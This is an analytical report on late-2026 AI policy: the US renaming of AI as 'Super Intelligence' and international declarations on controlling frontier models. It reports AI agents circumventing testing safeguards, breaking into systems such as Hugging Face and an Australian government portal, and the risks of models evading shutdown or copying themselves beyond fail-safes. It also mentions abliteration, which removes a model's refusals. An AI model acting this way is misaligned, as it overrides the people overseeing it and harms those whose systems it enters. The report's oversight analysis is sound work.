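Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands", which amounts to loss of control, though the summary doesn't use that phrase. The summary mentions frontier AI but not AGI. It doesn't mention automated AI research either, although The Standard reported that the bill would also restrict systems that could help to create a superintelligence.

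Neither version of the bill had become law by December. Sanders planned to revive it when the new Congress met in January, according to TechRadar. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, counted at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need many Republican votes. If the bill passed, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, named with a term that the executive branch does not acknowledge.

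### How far the term travelled

The American government also used its new term abroad. On 4 October, five days after the order, the White House announced that 16 other countries had endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science at a forum in Japan. It said the ministers there recognised an opportunity to use "super intelligence, or SI" to speed up discovery and run experiments autonomously on a large scale. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists the countries, which include Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Indonesia, but not France, India or China.

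This is automated research in general, as in the 2025 Genesis Mission order. The reported contents don't mention AI developing AI, loss of control or AGI. Curry (2026), in *Don’t be dazzled by fools’ gold*, found the one-page document sensible and "rather innocuous", and noted that it commits the signatories to nothing specific. He called its subject simply "AI". He also reported that Germany's association of university rectors had questioned the phrase "new institutional models" because the rectors worried about politicians directing research. The new name for AI doesn't seem to have been part of their complaint.

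Kratsios led the initiative. Kazakhstan's state news agency, Qazinform, used his term "super intelligence (SI)" when describing the text in *Kazakhstan backs US-led Kyoto Vision for a ‘Golden Age of Science’*, but went back to "artificial intelligence" when explaining what the Super Intelligence Force does. Governments rarely negotiate a text in five days, so the Americans probably put the term into a draft that the others had already more or less accepted. The endorsements show that 16 governments didn't think the word worth disputing, but they are poor evidence that any of them had adopted it.

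The San Francisco Declaration, which the State Department announced on 15 November, records some reluctance to adopt the new term. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed it with the United States. In a footnote, the signatories explained that for some participants "Super Intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence". At Bletchley, governments had dealt with their differences by choosing phrases that each could read in its own way. The footnote similarly let the United States keep its term, but it stated the difference openly.

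VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster, reported that the declaration covers the theft and smuggling of technology, economic coercion, and the security of ports, energy and communications. The declaration isn't about highly capable AI, and nothing in VOA's account concerns AGI, loss of control or automated AI research. It belongs to Pax Silica, an initiative on technology supply chains that Jacob Helberg launched with five other countries in December 2025. Helberg, a senior State Department official, had served on the commission that in 2024 called for a race to AGI.

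Translation removes any distinction that the capitals and the space in "Super Intelligence" were meant to make. Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, translated the term as *sverkhintellekt* in its headline and *superintellekt* further down. Either word can also mean superintelligence in the research sense, so a Russian reader can't tell from the noun whether Trump had renamed existing AI or announced the arrival of machines that surpass humanity.

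### What is known of the SEC plan

Federal agencies mostly complied. According to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian summary that draws largely on The Atlantic, the departments of energy, labour and homeland security rewrote their websites, though traces of the old name remained. The Pentagon renamed its digital and AI office. In October Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, asked a journalist to use the new term. Trump sometimes forgot to use it, and said "AI" in an interview that month.

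He had less success outside the government. On 8 October he posted that the White House regarded anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty. Musk did correct himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, SpaceXAI became SpaceXSI, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, supported the change.

On 28 November, the day the legal definition was due, Trump complained that Fox News host Shannon Bream had kept saying "artificial". He wrote that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* has the full post. The Straits Times reported that neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details when Bloomberg asked.

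IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* noted that Trump hadn't said who would have to use the term. The SEC has no obvious power over what a television host calls a technology. For listed companies, the most direct route would be for the SEC to define "super intelligence" under its authority to define terms, and then warn them that a similar expression would mislead investors.

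That argument would be hard to make, because the new term is more misleading than the old one. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. A company that told shareholders its spam filter was "Super Intelligence" would be exaggerating much more, at least to anyone who knew what the term means in research.

The courts are another obstacle. 72news.ru cites a 2015 appeals court ruling that the SEC could not force companies to use particular wording. This was evidently the case about minerals from central African war zones, in which the judges objected to making companies describe their own products as not "conflict free". William Birdthistle, who used to run the SEC's investment management division, thought that all the agency's tools together would not be enough to enforce the term.

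The claim therefore rests on one post. However, the SEC had changed its own usage. Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reported that on 3 December the agency published a statement by Hohl titled "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting". By adopting the term in its own documents, the SEC was doing what the September order asks of the executive branch, but that is far from making companies use it.

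### Is it a good name?

The case for the new name starts with the word "artificial", which has always been an odd description of software that does real work and can sound like "fake", as Trump complained. Governments often rename things to improve their image, usually without harm. Arnold & Porter concluded that this order changes very little for most companies in the near future, so it also costs them little.

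The renaming was probably meant mainly to improve AI's image. The poll that the Hindustan Times cited found that 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI, and Bloomberg also described the renaming as an attempt to repair the public's view of the technology. The later Hindustan Times article gave a slightly different motive, that Trump wanted to allay concerns industry leaders had raised about the risks of unbridled development. "Superintelligence" is a strange choice for that purpose, because those leaders use the term for what worries them most, and hearing that it has arrived is unlikely to reassure frightened voters.

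The renaming had no visible effect on voters by the midterms. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The poll is a poor test of the renaming, because the new name was only five weeks old and the poll didn't ask about it.

The main objection to the new name is that people already needed the word "superintelligence" for machines far beyond human ability. If the members of the Pentagon's committee on AGI conclude that such machines are likely, they will want to use the word, but their readers will have spent months seeing it applied to chatbots. They could write "superintelligence in the research sense", but having to explain the term first would take some of the force out of their warning.

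The same confusion affects accident reports. An "SI incident" could be a faulty fraud detector at a tax office or a model that has escaped its developer's control. "AI incident" was no clearer, but it didn't suggest the more alarming reading. Opponents of the Sanders-Casar bill can also now describe it as a ban on super intelligence, which under the government's definition means all AI, and its sponsors would have to explain that it doesn't ban spam filters.

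The new name does less damage in law, at least until Congress acts. The statutes still say "artificial intelligence", and a lawyer who sees "Super Intelligence" in an agency document can look up the definition in section 3. The name causes problems mostly in speech, headlines and translation, where nobody sees a definition and where most people hear warnings about AI.

Some critics objected less to the word than to being forced to use it. Billy Binion of the libertarian magazine Reason compared Trump's demand to the policing of language that conservatives dislike in progressives. This is a good argument against an SEC mandate but a weaker one against the September order, since governments routinely tell their own officials what to call things.

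### What a word count would find

Before September 2026, counting how often American officials wrote "superintelligence" was a crude but reasonable way to study how they thought about AI, because they had to choose the word over the much more common "AI". After that, the count mostly reflects compliance with the order to rename AI.

Suppose an agency's website mentioned AI 1,000 times in August and used "superintelligence" ten times, always in the research sense. Its staff then replace every "AI" with "Super Intelligence". A search for "superintelligence" that ignores capitals and spaces now finds 1,010 mentions, 101 times as many as before, although nobody at the agency has changed their views. The ten passages that express a view about superintelligence now make up less than 1% of the results.

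VOA's report on the San Francisco Declaration uses "SI" and "AI" six times each, with no difference in meaning. It reports Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, as saying that "SI" should benefit all humanity. She was presumably speaking of *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. A researcher who relied on that sentence would count her among the Chinese officials who talk about super intelligence because of the American broadcaster's house style.

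A better test is whether replacing the term with "AI" changes the meaning of the sentence. "The department uses SI to process claims" means the same with either term, so the choice of "SI" is not evidence of a belief about progress. The replacement would change Sanders's bill, because banning AI is different from banning superintelligence. In a later speech he also said that AI was advancing "at a pace once thought unimaginable", a direct claim about speed that would be evidence of his beliefs whichever term he used.

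The September order is some evidence of how the White House saw AI progress, since Trump wrote in it that capabilities were advancing rapidly. The thousands of later documents that use "Super Intelligence" because of the order add no further evidence. The order didn't replace "frontier", which officials still have to choose to use, so in American texts after September 2026 that word is a better guide than "Super Intelligence" to whether the writer has the most capable models in mind.

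## September to December 2026: declarations on the control of frontier models

On 21 September 2026, the day before Donald Trump urged the UN General Assembly to call AI "superintelligence", the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a statement of about 250 words at UN headquarters in New York. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), keeps the word "frontier" from Bletchley but doesn't define it. The Finnish title uses "most advanced" instead, and the Swedish title uses "advanced", so the two leaders were evidently not relying on a technical meaning.

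The leaders wrote that "the rapid development of frontier AI models" poses serious risks if it is not managed properly. At Bletchley, governments had called the change in AI both rapid and uncertain. The signatories of the Call, like the G7 at Evian, no longer called it uncertain. They cited a stronger warning from "leading scientists and executives" that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". This warning compares the speed of AI with the speed of governments, so a prime minister could agree with it without having a view on when AI will reach a particular level.

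The Straits Times pointed out in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that the signatories didn't ask for a slowdown. But Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who head some of the companies the governments wanted to oversee, had all called for one earlier that month.

The Call was much more direct about what AI had already done. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments had written about what models might do one day. The Call's drafters wrote that they had "recently" seen capable systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". This closely matches the summer's breaches, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The drafters named no company, but they gave the incidents as a reason for acting, which is strong evidence that the breaches helped prompt the Call.

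### Human control and a tripwire

The leaders wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The word "remain" implies that people are in control now, which is slightly at odds with the sentence about break-ins. "Control" in the title could mean either people keeping control of AI systems or governments controlling the companies that make them, and most of the proposals concern the companies. The Call doesn't contain the phrase "loss of control".

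The UN used stronger words. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel released a brief on AI safety and "risks from loss of human control" on the same day as the call, and that Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both. Five days earlier, he had listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

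The signatories wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and they wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Call therefore used thresholds to determine when states should meet, whereas ministers in Seoul had wanted them to mark the point at which a model's risks become severe.

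If governments set a tripwire at AI agents completing a month-long research project without help, they would have to meet once a model did so, whether or not they thought it was AGI or believed it would lead to superintelligence. A tripwire therefore lets governments prepare for very capable AI without first agreeing on a forecast. But someone has to choose the capability, which would restart the argument about which capabilities matter. The Call sets no thresholds and isn't binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted.

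Counts of the signatories differ. On 21 September the official list had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland had signed. The Straits Times gave the correct total but called Singapore the only Asian signatory, although Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates were also on the list. France, Britain, China and the United States were not on it. The organisers left the statement open for others to endorse, and press lists differ on whether France joined later.

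The open list made it easier to write plainly, because a government that disliked the wording could decline to sign. The Call therefore shows what 20 governments were willing to sign, but it is little evidence of what the major AI powers would have accepted.

### Who said "superintelligence" at the Security Council

France chaired the Security Council that month and called a meeting on AI and international security for 23 September. Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio spoke as guests.

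Only the United States is reported to have used the word "superintelligence", which it did repeatedly. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". He wanted "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence" and spoke of law enforcement against its "harmful uses".

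Kratsios was using Trump's new name for AI in general, six days before the renaming order made it official. "AI" could replace "superintelligence" in each of these phrases without changing the meaning, and nations can't adopt a machine far beyond human ability that nobody has built. The reporters wrote the name as one lower-case word, like the research term, because they couldn't hear capitals or a space. In dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, Kratsios also calls the United States the leader in "frontier superintelligence", still needing "frontier" to single out the best models.

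He described the pace of AI much as the Call did, agreeing that the technology was advancing rapidly, but said this was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with global institutions. Washington and the Call's signatories therefore disagreed about what governments should do, not about whether AI was moving fast, and this disagreement isn't visible from the word "rapid" alone.

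The company heads' reported remarks came closer to the research meaning of superintelligence but did not use the term. According to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*, Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and that AI might develop too quickly for people to understand what was happening or step in. Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes Amodei on the danger of "model capabilities accelerating beyond developers' ability to control them". He wanted common tests for loss-of-control risks and ways for states to check each other's commitments.

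Bengio told the UN Security Council that the companies themselves admitted catastrophic risks, and he called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He rejected the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, saying that their own choices had created it.

The other governments mostly spoke about testing, control and access. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British minister calls for rigorous testing of "frontier AI models" and says of the companies' warnings that "they are right". He doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities must develop in step with people's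 ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Taken literally, this would require slowing AI down whenever safety research fell behind, which goes further than anything in the Call.

Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted human control over AI, but thought each state should choose its own controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, gave equal weight to development and security, and complained that "certain major Powers" were trying to keep a technological monopoly.

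None of the reported speeches contains the term AGI. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* mentions warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control, but only in the reporter's background to the meeting, and it quotes no delegate saying so.

The meeting produced no agreed text, so these terms did not appear in one. *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24, says the meeting ended without an international agreement or a shared limit on the pace of development.

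On the same day, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a government website. RMF24 identified the site as a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. Albanese had signed the Call two days earlier. He may have signed because of the break-in, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

### A headline about a "superintelligence race"

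The day after the Council met, the Future of Life Institute published a statement by its president under the headline "World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race". Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reports that Guterres called for "responsible pacing", that Emmanuel Macron and Finland's Alexander Stubb pressed for stronger controls, and that Trump rejected any international scheme. The headline misrepresents the leaders' vocabulary, since Aguirre quotes none of them using the word "superintelligence". He uses it himself only in the headline. He also credits the Call to 22 countries, probably by counting the names.

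Someone who relied on the headline would conclude that governments had accepted a forecast which they had avoided. One could defend the headline as a description of the leaders' target rather than their words, because leading companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, and a leader who wants control of frontier models is in effect asking to restrain those companies. But a government may want models tested because they break into computers, which is a reason the Call gives, and have no opinion about superintelligence.

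The Call doesn't mention recursive self-improvement, which the institute wanted to restrict. Aguirre sought a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Four days later his director of policy, Mark Brakel, responded to the Call with a statement urging pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

### The Paris Declaration of 9 November

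On 9 November, governments and companies signed a declaration at a meeting France hosted in Paris. Apart from the city and the host, it has no connection with the Paris statement of February 2025. Its full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the American and Chinese governments are not listed.

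The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on 9 November, lists only six states and does not include Japan, Sierra Leone or Britain. It also lists a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI, and four signatories from civil society, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Dutch version of 10 November omits these five signatories without explanation.

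The Dutch version also adds one word, "verification", to the areas in which the participants agree that results are urgent. The Canadian version listed "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". Verification usually means checking whether others are keeping their promises. Amodei had asked the Security Council for it, and the Call had proposed an institution that could do it.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Nine governments thus signed a text that used the phrase "loss of control", which the Bletchley signatories had avoided. They also said the danger might arise because people let a model act with less supervision or because it pursues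 aims its developers didn't intend.

Developers committed to "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down "model operations within their control". The commitment also covers training and a company's own use of its models, which closes a gap in earlier texts. In Seoul, the ministers had dealt with models available commercially or to the public, which left out internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

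The promise would not necessarily have stopped that attack. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were probably responsible, and a company can't switch off something it hasn't noticed. The declaration partly addresses this by calling for real-time monitoring of "emergent capabilities", though a model can also misuse an ability its developers already know about. The words "within their control" limit the promise further, because a developer's mechanism might no longer reach a model that had copied itself to somebody else's servers. The companies also promised only to have the mechanisms, without saying what would make them use one.

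The heading on incidents is firmer than the text below it. In the heading, the signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". In the text, they "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for sharing information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents", and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The phrase "AI control incidents" presents failures of control as events that people can classify and report, like data breaches, and not only as hypothetical.

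Some passages reflect the companies' interests. Developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", which means editing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Anyone who can download a model can try this. But Hugging Face and Mistral depend on open-weight development, the release of models for others to download, and the same sentence protects its benefits. Delangue had given the Security Council an argument for such models when he said that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

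The Call's demands also became softer when companies took part. The leaders in New York had wanted mandatory testing before release, but in Paris developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Capability thresholds disappeared, and the proposed international institution became a possible "cooperation mechanism". However, the signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. How much this promise requires depends on the standards each country adopts.

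| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | "Rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI" | Evaluation must "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities" | Weakened: no claim about speed |
| Frontier AI | Defined by comparison with the best models of the day | "Frontier models", undefined | Kept, without the definition |
| Control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "Growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control" | Strengthened |
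| Unpredictability | Capabilities "not fully understood" and "hard to predict" | Monitoring of "emergent capabilities" | From an admission to a task |
| Severity | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Serious harm", "large-scale damages" | Weakened |
| Misuse | Cybersecurity and biotechnology | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Broadened |
| Borders | Many risks are "inherently international" | Risks and opportunities are "inherently global" | Little change |
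| Openness | Encourages developers to be transparent | Developers "commit to disclose" capabilities, limitations and known risks | Strengthened |
| Shutdown | No mention | Mechanisms covering training and internal use | Added |
| Incidents | No mention | Sharing information on "AI control incidents" | Added |
| Whistleblowers | No mention | Secure, confidential channels | Added |
| AGI, superintelligence, automated AI research | No mention | No mention | None |

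Over three years, governments' wording became more specific about how things go wrong and what developers should do, but less specific about how fast AI is advancing and how bad the outcome could be. The less alarming language does not necessarily mean that governments had become less concerned.

The signatories cite the Call, the Security Council meeting, Evian, the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process as groundwork, which is strong evidence that those earlier efforts shaped the declaration. The declaration mentions no incident, but the Call does, which is moderate evidence that the summer's breaches influenced the new wording. The signatories do not cite Bletchley or France's own 2025 summit, whose statement did not address frontier models or control.

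The return of "control" might be due to the smaller group of countries, but not to a change of host, because France hosted both Paris meetings. China and India were among the nearly 60 countries that signed in 2025, and neither signed in 2026. Only five of the nine states had been at Bletchley. A small group of willing governments, joined by companies that already test for loss of control, could probably have agreed on the phrase a year or two earlier. The evidence doesn't show exactly how much the incidents and the choice of participants each contributed, but the clauses on internal use and control incidents owe more to the incidents, because those clauses closely match what had just happened.

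### Shenzhen, the Council again and the road to Miami

The leaders of the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries, did not join these declarations. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping spoke of keeping AI under human control and Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave the account of what the two sides agreed. His description is weaker evidence of the agreement's wording than a text signed by both sides would be, and the two governments had already described their September talks differently.

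Xi's phrase is also easy for governments to share, because it can refer to quite different things. When Xi met Joe Biden in November 2024, they agreed that people rather than AI should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan made a similar demand at another Security Council debate on 24 November 2026. According to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026), Pakistan's ambassador warned that technology was leaving leaders less time to decide and called for restraint to prevent miscalculation.

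Even an obedient AI system could create that danger by giving a general a wrong warning and four minutes to act on it. Loss of control in the Paris Declaration is a different problem, in which people can't direct or stop the system itself. A government could promise human control of its missiles and do nothing about a model that escapes from a laboratory. Counting every official mention of "human control" would therefore mix promises about weapons with promises about controlling AI models.

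The United States was due to host the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in Miami in December. Kratsios had told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", so the host was unlikely to propose a text like the one from Paris. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, had more ambitious plans. The foreign secretary told the Council in September that AI would be central to Britain's presidency and that Britain wanted a single set of global principles and standards. He listed jobs, children, cybersecurity, biosecurity, national security and financial stability as subjects. He did not list loss of control, but Britain signed the Paris text containing that phrase less than seven weeks later.

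### Why the wording stayed plain

One explanation for the plain wording is that leaving out a forecast made it possible for governments to agree on duties. A text that mentioned AGI would have needed either a long negotiation or a vague definition. Governments can agree much more easily that a company should be able to switch off a model, a duty that makes sense whether AI stops improving tomorrow or surpasses people in 2028.

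The Paris Declaration supports this explanation. Its shutdown clause is more useful than a paragraph about superintelligence would have been, and it would apply to a superintelligent system in training as much as to a badly behaved coding agent. The American renaming gave the signatories another reason to avoid "superintelligence", since using the word might have seemed to endorse Trump's term. But the renaming can't explain why the Call omitted the word, because Finland and Norway launched the Call a day before his speech.

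The less flattering explanation is that governments still won't say they are worried that AI might soon speed up its own development. Barrot and Guterres both talked about the pace of AI progress in September, but nobody turned that into a duty in November. A duty written for today's incidents may be inadequate if AI does start to speed up its own development, because companies' monitoring, national standards and incident reports may all work too slowly. The public can't tell from these texts whether anyone considered the problem.

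The practical explanation fits AGI and superintelligence well but automated AI research badly. Testers can measure parts of automated AI research without settling the disputed threshold for human-level intelligence. The EU's code of practice had listed it as a capability in 2025, and Anthropic had published figures on how much of its code Claude wrote. The governments in Paris could have asked developers to report how much of their research AI systems were doing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI could have answered.

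"Internal use" may have been meant to cover this, since a laboratory that automates its research uses its models internally. But a company could automate most of its research, keep a working off switch and report no incidents, and it would have kept its promise under that clause even if its models were improving faster every month. Governments might not learn how fast it was progressing until it finished its next model.
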